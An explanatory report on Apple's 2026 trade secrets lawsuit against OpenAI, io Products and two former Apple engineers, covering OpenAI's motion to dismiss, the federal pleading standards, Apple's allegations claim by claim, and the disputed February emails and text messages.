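# OpenAI's motion to dismiss Apple's trade secrets lawsuit

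## The dispute and the test for dismissing a lawsuit

On August 5, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked a federal court in San Jose, California, to dismiss a lawsuit Apple had filed on July 10, which accuses OpenAI of taking secret information about consumer hardware. On November 27, OpenAI filed counterclaims, or claims of its own against Apple, accusing it of pressuring hardware suppliers and taking OpenAI's secrets. Four days later, *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* (Dent, 2026) reported how many secrets Apple says OpenAI took. *OpenAI Adds Supplier Access, Employee and Trade-Secret Claims Against Apple* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that neither side's allegations are court findings, and it mentions no ruling on the motion to dismiss. Under the judge's schedule, the companies will not face off until July 2027, according to *Apple and OpenAI won't face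 off over trade secrets until July 2027* (AppleInsider, 2026).

### The parties and their history

Apple is suing five defendants. Two of them, the Delaware nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, make up what the public knows as OpenAI. OpenAI Group PBC is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) treats the two entities as one.

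The third is io Products, a hardware start-up that Tang Yew Tan and other former Apple executives founded in 2024. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying io for about $6.5 billion. Apple argues that io is an "alter ego" of OpenAI, meaning that OpenAI controls it so thoroughly that a court may disregard their legal separation. It says the companies share an address and io's chief executive has been an OpenAI employee since 2023. Apple still wants io bound by name because it says io could otherwise set up another shell company and carry on. io's best-known founder is Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, whom Gupta (2026) lists as a co-founder alongside Tan in *OpenAI files counterclaims against Apple in hardware secrets case*. Apple did not sue Ive, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*.

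The other two defendants are former Apple employees. Tan spent 24 years at Apple, finishing as vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Chang Liu worked on iPhone electronics at Apple for eight years and left for OpenAI on January 22, 2026. Both signed the Intellectual Property Agreement (IPA), the confidentiality contract Apple requires employees to sign. Apple accuses Liu of downloading its files after he left, and Tan of using job interviews to draw out its secrets. Both men and OpenAI deny wrongdoing.

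Apple and OpenAI were still partners when the lawsuit began. *OpenAI seeks dismissal of Apple's trade secrets lawsuit* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes how iPhone users can get ChatGPT's answers through Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and buy a ChatGPT subscription from the phone's settings menu. *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the relationship had cooled by the time Apple sued. It dates the growing tension to the past year and links it partly to OpenAI's work with Ive. Apple says in a footnote that the ChatGPT agreement "is not at issue here", but OpenAI's lawyers raised the subject anyway. Their motion calls the suit a pretext, meant to make up for Apple's trouble keeping its staff and building AI into its products. Whether or not that is true, a plaintiff's motive for suing is not part of the test for dismissal.

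Only the outline of OpenAI's hardware plans is public. Citing press reports, Apple says that OpenAI arranged in 2025 to work with Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and engaged two other established Apple suppliers, Luxshare and Goertek, for components. By November 2025, OpenAI had confirmed that its first prototypes were finished. Jaiswal reported that analysts believe the product is a phone or some other device, while OpenAI's lawyers would say only that the company is building something "entirely new".

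Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. It could have done little to stop them from leaving, because California voids almost every contract that bars a worker from joining a competitor. A company there that loses engineers to a rival has to rely on confidentiality instead. The workers may take their general skill and experience with them, but not the company's secrets. Apple concedes in the complaint that some of OpenAI's staff will inevitably know confidential information about Apple. It has to show that someone wrongfully took, passed on or used that information.

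### What a trade secret plaintiff has to show

Apple's main claims rest on the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a 2016 federal law that lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Before then, owners sued mostly under state law. Apple also claims that Liu and Tan broke the IPA. This is a state contract claim, and the federal court can hear it only because it arises from the same facts as the DTSA claims. If the judge dismissed the DTSA claims at the outset, the judge could also decline to hear the contract claims, and Apple would have to take them to a California state court.

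A plaintiff under the DTSA has to establish four things.

1. The information is a trade secret. It can be technical, financial or commercial, but it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means.
2. The plaintiff owns it.
3. The plaintiff took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
4. The defendant misappropriated it.

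The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which is easy to show for an iPhone.

Misappropriation, the most complicated element, covers acquiring a secret by improper means, as well as disclosing or using it without the owner's consent. In each case, the defendant must have known, or had reason to know, of the wrongdoing. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing somebody else to break one. They do not include taking a rival's product apart to see how it works, or arriving at the same idea independently. Because wrongful acquisition is enough without any use, OpenAI's statement that its device is entirely new, even if true, would answer only the allegation that Apple's secrets went into the product, not an allegation that somebody downloaded files he had no right to.

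A plaintiff who proves all this can recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains or, failing that, a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages. The court can also forbid further use of the secret. It cannot use the DTSA to stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just on what the person knows.

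According to Jaiswal, OpenAI's lawyers argue that Apple describes its trade secrets only as "generalized product development categories" and does not plausibly accuse any defendant of misappropriating one.

### How a motion to dismiss works

A federal lawsuit starts with a complaint, which under Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure needs only a short and plain statement of why the plaintiff is entitled to relief. Rule 12(b)(6) lets the defendant argue early in the case that the law provides no remedy even if every fact in the complaint is true. The judge decides this from the complaint and a narrow class of related documents, without hearing testimony or choosing between two versions of events.

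For fifty years this was a low bar. Under a 1957 Supreme Court decision, *Conley v. Gibson*, a complaint survived unless it was beyond doubt that the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would entitle it to win. The Court raised the bar in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone subscribers had accused the regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete, and their main evidence was that the companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Court ordered the complaint dismissed because companies might well have done the same without an agreement. Two years later, in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, the Court extended this approach to all federal civil cases. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom the government had detained in New York after the September 11 attacks, had sued the attorney general and the director of the FBI for discrimination. The Court set aside his statements that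 the two had devised a discriminatory policy because they were conclusions without supporting facts, and held that a lawful explanation fit the remaining facts better.

Judges have since worked in two steps. They first disregard statements that merely repeat the legal test, then take the remaining facts as true and decide whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. This plausibility standard requires more than a bare possibility but less than a probability. Apple's complaint contains both kinds of statement. Its statement that Apple has at all times taken "reasonable measures" to protect its secrets only restates the statute and would carry no weight on its own. Its descriptions of the IPA, the yearly training course, the badge-controlled buildings and the project folders open only to staff on the project are factual allegations, which the judge has to accept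 as true at this stage.

In a hypothetical case, a pottery firm sues a rival that has hired its chemist. The firm alleges in its first complaint that it owns valuable secrets about glazes, that the chemist knew them, that the rival's new mugs are suspiciously good, and that the rival must therefore have stolen the secrets. The complaint fails because it doesn't identify the secrets, and because hiring a good chemist and then making better mugs is consistent with lawful competition.

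Suppose instead the firm says that its crackle glaze depends on a sequence of seven kiln temperatures, which it kept in a restricted file and disclosed only under confidentiality agreements. It also says that the chemist downloaded the file two days after resigning, and that in May the rival ordered a kiln programmed with the same seven temperatures. This complaint would survive a motion to dismiss. The rival may later show that the sequence was already in an old textbook, but that question is decided later, on the evidence. Without the kiln order, the firm would still have a decent claim against the chemist but a much weaker one against the rival, so a judge has to assess a complaint separately for each defendant.

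The judge in San Jose must follow the rulings of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Starr v. Baca* (2011), that court held that a complaint survives when plaintiff and defendant each offer a plausible explanation, unless the defendant's is so convincing that the plaintiff's becomes implausible. OpenAI's motion relies heavily on innocent explanations. According to Claims Journal, the company's lawyers say that Tan's interviews followed normal industry practice and that Liu was helping former colleagues who had asked him where to find things. Under *Starr*, these explanations would not be enough to dismiss the case if they were only as plausible as Apple's.

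The second refinement is that the Ninth Circuit lets plaintiffs plead some facts "on information and belief", without first-hand knowledge, when the defendant holds those facts or when other facts make the belief reasonable. Apple needs this latitude because it admits it has "virtually no visibility" into what happened inside OpenAI and io. The latitude has limits, which have already helped OpenAI in another case. On June 15, 2026, another federal judge in California dismissed a trade secret suit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, as Law360 reported in *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

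xAI had already corrected its complaint once, and the judge refused it another try. A first dismissal is usually less final. Judges often dismiss some claims and keep others, and they commonly grant leave to amend, which is permission to file a corrected complaint. Only a dismissal with prejudice bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claims again.

Surviving the motion would prove very little about whether Apple's claims are true. It would open the way to full discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. That is a serious burden for two companies this secretive, as Axios observed in *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). The later tests are harder and depend on evidence. To get a preliminary injunction, an order restraining OpenAI while the case runs, Apple would ordinarily have to show that it is likely to win,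 that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. The judge would weigh sworn statements from both sides. At trial, Apple would have to persuade a jury that its account is more likely true than not. A judge could therefore find Apple's complaint sufficient and still refuse an injunction, and a jury could then decide for either side.

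### The judge and the sequence of events

The case went first to Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi and passed in July to District Judge Edward J. Davila. Unlike a magistrate judge, who can decide a civil case outright only if all the parties consent, a district judge can dismiss one without their consent. In January 2026, Davila dismissed parts of a class action against Apple over data tracking but gave the plaintiffs one last chance to amend them, although he wrote that he doubted they could fix the problems, according to MacRumors' *Apple Defeats Privacy Law Claims in California Data Tracking Suit* (2026).

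*Apple vs. OpenAI* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that Apple answered OpenAI's motion with a 32-page brief and that the court set October 1 for arguments on dismissal and on Apple's request for faster discovery. On October 13, Davila partly granted the discovery request without deciding Apple's claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). A day later, OpenAI made its own accusation, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

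The date of Apple's injunction request is slightly uncertain. Claims Journal dates it to August 4, a day before OpenAI's motion, but Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* dates the wider accusations that accompanied it to Monday, August 3.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Tan and other former Apple executives found io Products |
| May 2025 | OpenAI announces its purchase of io |
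| January 22, 2026 | Liu leaves Apple for OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Apple writes to OpenAI with its concerns and, Apple says, gets no reply |
| July 10 | Apple files its 41-page complaint |
| July | The case passes from DeMarchi to Davila |
| August 3 | Apple says at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information |
| August 3 or 4 | Apple asks for a preliminary injunction |
| August 5 | OpenAI files its motion to dismiss |
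| By August 20 | Apple files its brief opposing dismissal |
| August 31 | OpenAI responds to the injunction request |
| October 1 | Date set for arguments on dismissal and faster discovery |
| October | The companies reach an agreement bearing on the injunction request |
| October 13 | Davila orders some early discovery |
| October 14 | OpenAI tells the court that a former employee took its files to Apple |
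| By October 29 | Davila sets a schedule running into 2027 |
| November 27 | OpenAI files counterclaims |
| By December 1 | Apple alleges the theft of 481 trade secrets |

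## What Apple alleges, and against whom

OpenAI moved to dismiss the complaint Apple filed on July 10. A judge ruling on that motion would have to assume the complaint's factual allegations are true, though no court has found that any of them are. Apple alleges that its secrets reached OpenAI through an engineer who kept opening Apple's files after he left the company, through job interviews with current Apple employees, and through suppliers under contract to Apple. It also accuses OpenAI of coaching new hires to leave Apple without attracting attention.

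### Where Apple got its evidence

Most of the evidence came from Apple's own devices and systems. Apple says it examined them and found messages that people had left on their work laptops. The best known are between Liu and Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a colleague who stayed at Apple until April 16, 2026, when she too left for OpenAI. Apple has not sued Peng, as Forlini noted. The messages were on a former colleague's laptop, apparently Peng's. Apple doesn't explain how they got there, but departing employees have to return their laptops, and signing in to a private messaging account on a work computer can leave copies of conversations on it.

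Apple rarely marks an allegation as resting on "information and belief", though it says that only discovery will show the full scale of what happened inside OpenAI and io. It uses that label, or an equivalent, for where Liu and Tan live, OpenAI's control of io's daily business, and one detail of how Liu helped Peng prepare for an interview. It states almost everything else as fact, including that OpenAI has been using Apple's secrets to develop hardware. Apple had no direct view of OpenAI's hardware work, so that claim is no stronger for being stated as fact.

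### Liu and the network storage

Apple says that around the time Liu left in January, he ignored its requests to sign a confidentiality reminder, arrange an exit interview and confirm that he had returned his devices. It says he also kept at least one work laptop. Within hours of leaving, he allegedly wrote to Peng, "I still have another computer". Apple says he planned to use that computer to look up confidential information and discuss it with her that evening, but Apple quotes only the remark about the computer. It says he also used Peng's work computer, which still had access to Apple's network, over the next few weeks.

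On or around February 9, Liu tried to open Apple's network storage, a cloud repository of engineering files and project documents. Apple cuts off this access when an employee leaves, but a bug in its login system, which Apple describes as rare and previously unknown, let him in. Liu allegedly told Peng about it with a "LOL" and called it "so funny". She replied, "I'm ready." Apple says it has since fixed the bug and that, based on its server logs, the few other users with the same access do not appear to have taken anything.

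Apple alleges that Liu then spent several weeks downloading dozens of files while developing hardware for OpenAI. The files included presentations, spreadsheets and a compilation of technical documents more than a thousand pages long, and many carried confidentiality labels. He also sent Peng links to particular project folders. Apple describes in some detail one presentation on making and testing the main circuit boards in its devices. It contains photographs, instructions for reading the test data, and a list of the equipment Apple uses and the faults each machine can detect.

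These downloads are the most concrete part of the complaint, because Apple gives an approximate date, a method and a description of what Liu took. Apple also alleges that he then used the files for OpenAI's benefit, but it identifies no design, part or decision at OpenAI that drew on them, and it concedes that only Liu and OpenAI know how they have exploited the material.

Apple alleges that Peng also gave Liu frequent updates for months on active projects, engineering details and vendor choices. It says Liu in turn coached her on copying files "to avoid trouble with the security team" and told her which confidential material to study before her interview at OpenAI. In one message, he told her that another candidate had "fumbled" Tan's questions about an unreleased product. Apple pleads on information and belief that he then used his access to the network storage to download material for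 her to study.

Liu also suggested they move their conversation to LINE, a messaging app. Apple takes this as a sign that he knew he was doing wrong. The suggestion also means Apple probably had only part of the correspondence when it sued. OpenAI has since published other messages from Liu in *apple is getting this wrong* to support a different account of his conduct.

### Tan and the job interviews

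Apple's case against Tan is mostly about recruiting. Apple says he used its internal code names in interviews to ask about unannounced products, and in one case asked, "What's the plan?" Another candidate allegedly began taking screenshots and downloading files about a highly confidential project a few hours before an interview in which Tan asked about it. Apple calls this an established pattern. It does not say how it knows what Tan asked that candidate. The story of the candidate who fumbled comes from Liu's description of someone else's interview.

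Apple has better evidence for what candidates were supposed to bring. In a message Apple found on a work device, Tan allegedly told an Apple employee to bring parts she had worked on, such as batteries, circuit boards, shields and systems-in-package, which combine several chips in a single unit. In other messages, OpenAI interviewers asked for "Actual parts" to use as props in "show and tell" sessions, and for housings and back glass in different colours. One candidate was surprised that people had brought parts and said he hadn't known they could take them from the office, a remark Apple quotes twice in slightly different words.

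OpenAI also asked candidates for a slide presentation called a "Technical Deep Dive". The instructions mentioned prototypes, design files, component choices, simulation software and how the candidate worked with vendors. Apple argues that nobody could answer in that much detail without revealing its secrets, and says it has seen no sign that OpenAI tried to prevent this. The complaint mainly quotes what OpenAI asked for, and does not identify a particular part that a candidate showed in an interview or a particular secret that one disclosed there.

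Two other allegations concern documents. In the months before he left Apple, Tan allegedly met with OpenAI or its collaborators, discussed meetings with a key Apple supplier, and began emailing himself information about suppliers. Apple makes this allegation in its introduction but not in its detailed account of Tan's conduct. It gives more space to an internal document marked "Need to Know", which describes the security steps managers take when an employee leaves. Apple says Tan "improperly retained or obtained" the document, evidently not knowing which. OpenAI staff allegedly called it "a checklist that Tang put together" and passed it to recruits before they gave notice.

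Apple makes the same accusations against other employees it does not name. It says that people leaving for OpenAI emailed themselves engineering data, manufacturing documents and material about AI, either at OpenAI's instruction "or for its benefit". The second claim is much weaker, because an employee could take files for OpenAI's benefit without anyone at OpenAI asking for them. In August, Apple told the court that it suspected at least 11 more former employees, Law360 reported.

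### The suppliers

The most specific allegation against the companies themselves concerns metal finishing. Apple says it spent years developing multi-step techniques that give its products their look and feel, and that an outside partner carries them out under a contract forbidding it to do the same confidential work for anyone else. OpenAI, alone or with io, allegedly had this partner perform the process for OpenAI's benefit and misled the partner into believing that Apple had agreed. Apple also alleges that Tan and other former Apple executives knew about the restrictions.

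If this is true, OpenAI used one of Apple's processes, whereas Apple cannot say that OpenAI used the files Liu downloaded. But Apple does not name the partner or the person who misled the partner, gives no date, and describes the process only in general terms. It quotes no message and does not explain how it found out.

Apple also says OpenAI approached a second supplier, whose work includes power and batteries. OpenAI allegedly used Apple's internal terminology to ask about specific confidential components, in questions only an Apple insider would have known to ask. Apple does not say whether the supplier answered.

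### The alleged concealment

Apple says OpenAI helped its recruits avoid notice during their last days at Apple. Tan allegedly warned them not to say where they were going, so they could stay as long as possible. OpenAI also advised them on avoiding the "dreaded walk out", in which Apple removes a departing employee at once instead of letting them work a standard two weeks' notice. Messages on work laptops told recruits that they "won't sign anything at the exit interview" and instructed them to let OpenAI know "asap" if Apple asked them to sign something.

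Apple alleges that employees leaving for OpenAI have recently begun to ignore Apple's security staff and leave without giving two weeks' notice. This is somewhat at odds with its accusation that OpenAI wanted them to stay through the notice period. Apple sees staying as a chance for employees to keep using its files and leaving abruptly as a way to avoid its checks, but it does not say which employees stayed and which left abruptly.

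### The five categories of trade secret

Apple does not set out its secrets one by one in the complaint. Instead, Apple describes five categories, each covering a large part of its hardware business:

1. **Hardware engineering and product design.** One example is the designs of unreleased products, which Apple keeps under code names.
2. **Manufacturing design, industrial design and process engineering.** This includes metal-finishing techniques and the custom machines Apple designs for its suppliers' factories.
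3. **Component technologies.** An example is the performance requirements Apple sets for battery systems it develops with suppliers.
4. **Testing, validation and development methods.** Apple includes its failure analyses and its knowledge of approaches that it tried and rejected, which could save a competitor from repeating the same mistakes.
5. **Supply chain, supplier relationships and business operations.** This covers the identities of specialised sub-suppliers, and also information about staff and their projects, which a rival could use to decide whom to recruit.

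In the fifth category, Apple also claims its knowledge of how all these pieces work together as a trade secret "in its own right".

Apple doesn't match the incidents to the categories, but some incidents fit easily. The presentation Liu allegedly downloaded belongs with testing methods, the finishing process with manufacturing, and the questions to the battery supplier with component technologies. One of the main disputes in OpenAI's motion is whether descriptions this broad are enough to identify a trade secret. Apple also says that any material that doesn't meet the statutory definition of a trade secret is still confidential information under the IPA. That would help Apple only on the contract claims against Liu and Tan.

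### The six claims

Apple divides its case into four trade secret claims and two contract claims.

| Claim | Defendant | Main facts alleged | Support in the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misappropriation under the DTSA | Liu | Entered the network storage after leaving, downloaded dozens of files, received updates from Peng | Quoted messages and a reference to server logs |
| 2. Misappropriation under the DTSA | Tan | Used code names in interviews, asked candidates for parts, kept or obtained the exit document | Quoted messages, but none for the supplier information he allegedly emailed himself |
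| 3. Misappropriation under the DTSA | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Drew out secrets in interviews, had a partner carry out the finishing process, questioned a battery supplier, benefited from the acts of Liu and Tan | Quoted messages about recruiting, none about suppliers |
| 4. Misappropriation under the DTSA | io Products | Nearly the same list as for OpenAI, including the finishing process | No quoted message that mentions io; OpenAI's control of io rests on information and belief |
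| 5. Breach of the IPA | Liu | Kept a laptop, took files, sought and received confidential information after leaving | The contract's terms and the messages behind claim 1 |
| 6. Breach of the IPA | Tan | Used confidential information in interviews, asked candidates to bring Apple's work, kept information for a competitor | The contract's terms and the messages behind claim 2 |

Apple's claim against io largely copies its claim against OpenAI. Apple lists the same improper acts in almost the same words, including unauthorised access to its systems, although it describes Liu as an OpenAI employee when he entered the network storage. Apple leaves out the exit document when it explains how io knew the information was secret. The metal-finishing allegation is the only one about a specific incident in which Apple names io as a participant. Much of the rest of the claim depends on treating io and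 OpenAI as a single business.

Unlike Tan, Liu has an employment contract that sends disputes to private arbitration instead of a trial. The contract makes an exception for preliminary injunctions, so Apple can ask the court to restrain Liu while the dispute continues. Apple asks for only preliminary relief in both claims against him. It says it will seek damages from the other four defendants at trial.

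Apple accuses Liu, OpenAI and io of "willful and malicious" misappropriation, the standard for extra damages under the DTSA. In its claim against Tan, Apple alleges only that his conduct was willful but still demands the extra damages.

Apple also anticipates an argument about where the alleged misappropriation took place, since many of its suppliers are overseas. The DTSA can apply to misappropriation abroad if someone committed an act in furtherance of it in the United States. Apple says each defendant did so by directing or supporting the conduct from California and developing products there for American consumers.

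Apple asks for a jury trial, damages, legal fees, and a declaration that the defendants have no right to its secrets. It also seeks orders that would bar them from possessing, using or disclosing the secrets, require them to return Apple's property, and forbid them to destroy evidence. The complaint does not specify an amount of damages. Apple does not directly ask the court to block OpenAI's device, although an order against using the secrets could have that effect if the device depends on them.

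### What Apple has added since July

Apple wrote the complaint without examining the laptop Liu kept. It recovered the laptop after suing and used it as new evidence in its request for faster discovery, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Former Engineer Used Stolen Trade Secrets at OpenAI* (2026). Reuters' *Apple Alleges OpenAI Employee Accessed Circuit Plans After Joining Startup* (2026) reports Apple's new allegation that Liu opened one of its circuit designs in March 2026 and trained an AI agent with its proprietary information. *Apple Claims OpenAI Took 481 Trade Secrets in Amended Lawsuit* (Qureshi, 2026) reports that Liu allegedly used Apple's designs at OpenAI in LTspice, a circuit simulation program, and taught the agent to run the simulations. This would be an example of Liu using Apple's secrets at OpenAI, and the July complaint contains none.

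Apple has also produced text messages from June 2026, a month before it sued, in which Liu allegedly told Peng to wipe personal devices and she agreed. Apple says they destroyed important evidence, according to Qureshi.

On November 30, Apple asked the court for permission to replace its complaint with a longer one. *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the list of alleged secrets has grown to 481 from the 104 Apple gave the defendants on August 3. As of December 2, the judge had not decided whether to allow the change.

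Much of the proposed complaint is about Tan. Faisal writes that, according to Apple, Tan copied his work laptop onto a personal MacBook Air in late January 2024, less than two weeks before his last day. The copy allegedly contained his entire work email account and tens of thousands of confidential files, including mock-ups of possible products, breakdowns of component costs, and employees' salaries and ratings. Tan said in a sworn statement on August 30 that he took "diligent steps" to remove all Apple information from his personal devices. Apple calls this "plainly false".

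According to *苹果升级对OpenAI的诉讼，指控前高管唐坦离职前拷贝了数万份机密文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Apple alleges that Tan consulted the files for more than a year from April 2024, put iPhone and Apple Watch manufacturing costs into presentations about the defendants' own device, and sent confidential material to colleagues. He also allegedly tried to remove confidentiality markings from some documents. Apple says that in May 2025 he moved some files to an external drive before deleting them from the laptop, and that he acknowledged the drive only when Apple asked about it during the lawsuit. The defendants say iCloud synced the files accidentally, which Apple disputes.

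These allegations are far more specific than the July complaint's account of Tan, which relies heavily on what he asked other people to bring or say. They may also have affected the motion to dismiss. According to IT之家, Apple says it told OpenAI about the copied laptop on November 12 and sent the defendants a draft of the new complaint on November 23. Apple says the defendants withdrew their motion to dismiss the original complaint and filed their counterclaims four days later.

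## OpenAI's public response and what the judge may take from it

On August 3, 2026, two days before it moved to dismiss the case, OpenAI published an unsigned post on its website titled "Apple is getting this wrong". In it, OpenAI called the lawsuit "careless, aggressive and oddly personal" and said that it neither has nor wants any of Apple's trade secrets. OpenAI released emails from February and text messages between Liu and his former colleagues at Apple with the post. Apple had asked for an injunction earlier the same day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple admits to accidentally emailing wrong person at OpenAI* (2026), and much of the post responds to that request. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires back at Apple, publishing private emails to counter trade-secret claims* that the post is not a legal response to the suit. OpenAI had to file any of this material in court to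 put it before the judge.

### The denial and the offer to cooperate

OpenAI went further in the post than it had before. In July it had said that it knew of no evidence for Apple's allegations, Axios reported, and that it had no interest in Apple's secrets. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple's Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) noted the change from "we have no interest" to "we do not have". The new wording goes beyond OpenAI's intentions to make a factual claim about what is on its computers and in its employees' accounts. OpenAI says it took the allegations seriously, but it doesn't describe any search. It also says that people who leave Apple can unknowingly keep access to Apple's files, which would make it hard for OpenAI, with more than 400 former Apple employees, to be sure that it doesn't have the secrets.

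In the post, OpenAI says little about Tan except that he has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. OpenAI published no document to support this and did not mention the parts that candidates brought to interviews.

OpenAI also says it offered to work with Apple to resolve the dispute. A July 20 email from Patrick Curran of Quinn Emanuel, OpenAI's outside law firm, provides some support for this. In the email, which Apple filed in court, Curran wrote that OpenAI would prefer to deal with any legitimate concerns quickly and collaboratively, and he was willing to negotiate a procedure for searching its systems. But he wanted Apple to identify its trade secrets first, because nobody can search for something as general as "Apple confidential information". He also objected to Apple's proposal that employees fill out questionnaires, possibly hundreds of them,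 and complained that Apple could not name the witnesses it wanted to question.

9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit* reports that Apple, too, set conditions after suing, offering to hold off on seeking an injunction if OpenAI agreed to five things, including preserving all evidence and allowing forensic inspection of devices and accounts. So OpenAI did make an offer, but the two sides disagreed about which side had to act first. Apple gave the defendants its first list of alleged secrets on August 3, the day it asked for the injunction.

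### The February emails

Apple says in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI in February with its concerns and that "OpenAI never responded". OpenAI replied in the post that Apple's lawyers had "emailed the wrong person after confusing two Asian last names". Neither statement is a fair summary of the emails.

At 5:53 p.m. on February 23, Gabriel Gross, an outside lawyer for Apple, emailed Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel. The subject line referred to former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information. Gross asked Chang to read an attached letter and say when he could discuss it. Thirteen minutes later, Gross sent Chang a second email, thanking him for a phone call and for offering to cooperate. Gross and Chang had never spoken; the second email was meant for Wang, a former Apple employee at OpenAI who had just phoned Gross.

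That evening, Chang wrote to two of Apple's in-house lawyers instead of replying to Gross. He accused Gross of lying about the call, and asked whether Gross really represented Apple and whether Apple had anyone else he could deal with. Gross explained his mistake and apologised the next morning. On February 25, one of the in-house lawyers confirmed that Gross's firm represented Apple and told Chang to send the firm any further questions. The published correspondence ends there. OpenAI says it has no record of hearing from Apple's lawyers again until the lawsuit, according to 9to5Mac's *How an email mistake derailed talks between Apple and OpenAI*.

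Only the second email went to the wrong person. Gross addressed the first to Chang by name, and a general counsel is the obvious recipient of such a letter. OpenAI also says Apple "now" concedes that the phone call never happened, but Gross conceded this in February, less than a day after his mistake.

OpenAI's most important claim about the emails is that Apple said it was "resolving any issues". A spokesperson told NBC News that Chang therefore thought the matter was settled and did not respond, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Lawyer for Apple Mixed Up Two OpenAI Employees' Names* (2026). In his apology, however, Gross wrote that Wang had called him and offered to cooperate with Apple "in resolving any issues". Gross also called Wang "one of the former Apple employees at issue", which implies that there were others, and he began by saying that he was following up on his letter. Chang could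 reasonably have concluded that Apple was sorting things out with Wang, but it is much harder to see why he would have thought Apple no longer wanted to talk to OpenAI.

Apple's wording also leaves out Chang's message to the in-house lawyers, which was a response of a kind, although it didn't address Apple's concerns. Apple gave a fuller account in August, when it told the court that OpenAI had answered none of Gross's three emails and, after Apple confirmed that Gross represented it, "again never responded". This matches the published emails, but Apple apparently didn't press OpenAI for an answer in the four and a half months before it sued.

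OpenAI is probably right that Apple did not raise the lawsuit's specific allegations in February. Apple says its investigation was at an early stage then and that it discovered the facts in the complaint later. The letter would show whether Apple raised them, but OpenAI did not publish it. The only letter named in the published list of attachments is labelled as a letter to Wang, so the emails don't make clear which letter Chang received.

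The DTSA does not require an owner to give a warning before suing, so none of this decides whether anyone misappropriated a trade secret. The letter could still help Apple show what OpenAI knew. If it included a warning that employees were holding Apple's information, OpenAI would have had reason to investigate from late February, and Apple says that Liu was still downloading files in April. In its August 26 reply brief, OpenAI argued that Apple's months of delay after the misdirected email undercut the claim of ongoing harm, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026). That argument is weak if Apple spent those months finding out what had happened, as Apple says it did.

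### Liu's messages with his former colleagues

The text messages run from January 22, Liu's last day at Apple, to March 5. Most are between Liu and one Apple employee, apparently the former manager whom Apple mentions in its court papers. OpenAI redacted the names and project details, so readers often can't tell what they are discussing.

In the first days, the two were transferring Liu's work files to the colleague, first trying a 64-gigabyte drive and then AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature. Liu let the colleague stay signed in to his personal iCloud account to finish the copying, but suggested signing out of his messages because material from his new company might appear there. The colleague signed out of the account on January 30, California time, and told Liu that he had declined to keep a copy of its contents.

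The colleague also asked Liu technical questions. On the evening of January 26, just before Liu was due to start at OpenAI, the colleague asked what Apple had decided to ship, and Liu explained the decision and the schedule behind it. On February 13, when Liu had been at OpenAI for more than two weeks, the colleague asked about another piece of engineering and apparently sent him an Apple schematic. Liu suggested people to ask but said the problem was that some of them were now "in my court", presumably meaning that they had also moved to OpenAI.

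On March 5, the colleague asked about a power circuit in a conversation that included other Apple employees. Liu told him which folder to look in, which diagram to look for and whom to contact. One of those employees wrote that this was "highly irregular" and asked to leave the conversation. The colleague said they would continue the discussion internally.

These messages support part of OpenAI's account. In its complaint, Apple described Liu as unresponsive when he left and did not mention that anyone at Apple had asked for his help. But in its August request for an injunction, Apple acknowledged that he had "seemed initially cooperative", had helped return information from his iCloud account and had answered former colleagues' questions. This makes it harder to treat every Apple file Liu had after January 22 as stolen. OpenAI also uses the messages to argue that Apple failed to protect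 its own secrets.

They are awkward for OpenAI as well. M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology site Spyglass, thought the "highly irregular" remark might be the most damning part. He also thought it looked bad for an OpenAI employee to discuss such things so openly with someone at Apple. The remark suggests that at least one Apple employee saw at once that the conversation was improper. But Liu was answering openly, in front of several Apple employees, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought he was passing on stolen information.

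The messages do not explain the downloads on which Apple bases its case against Liu. Apple says he got into its cloud storage five times, the last on April 27, and downloaded 37 documents, as Daring Fireball reported from Apple's filings. Apple's forensic expert, Daniel Roffman, gave the details in a partly redacted sworn declaration. The published messages about copying files concern iCloud, but Apple says in a footnote to its injunction request that an outside company hosts the storage and that the downloads have nothing to do with iCloud.

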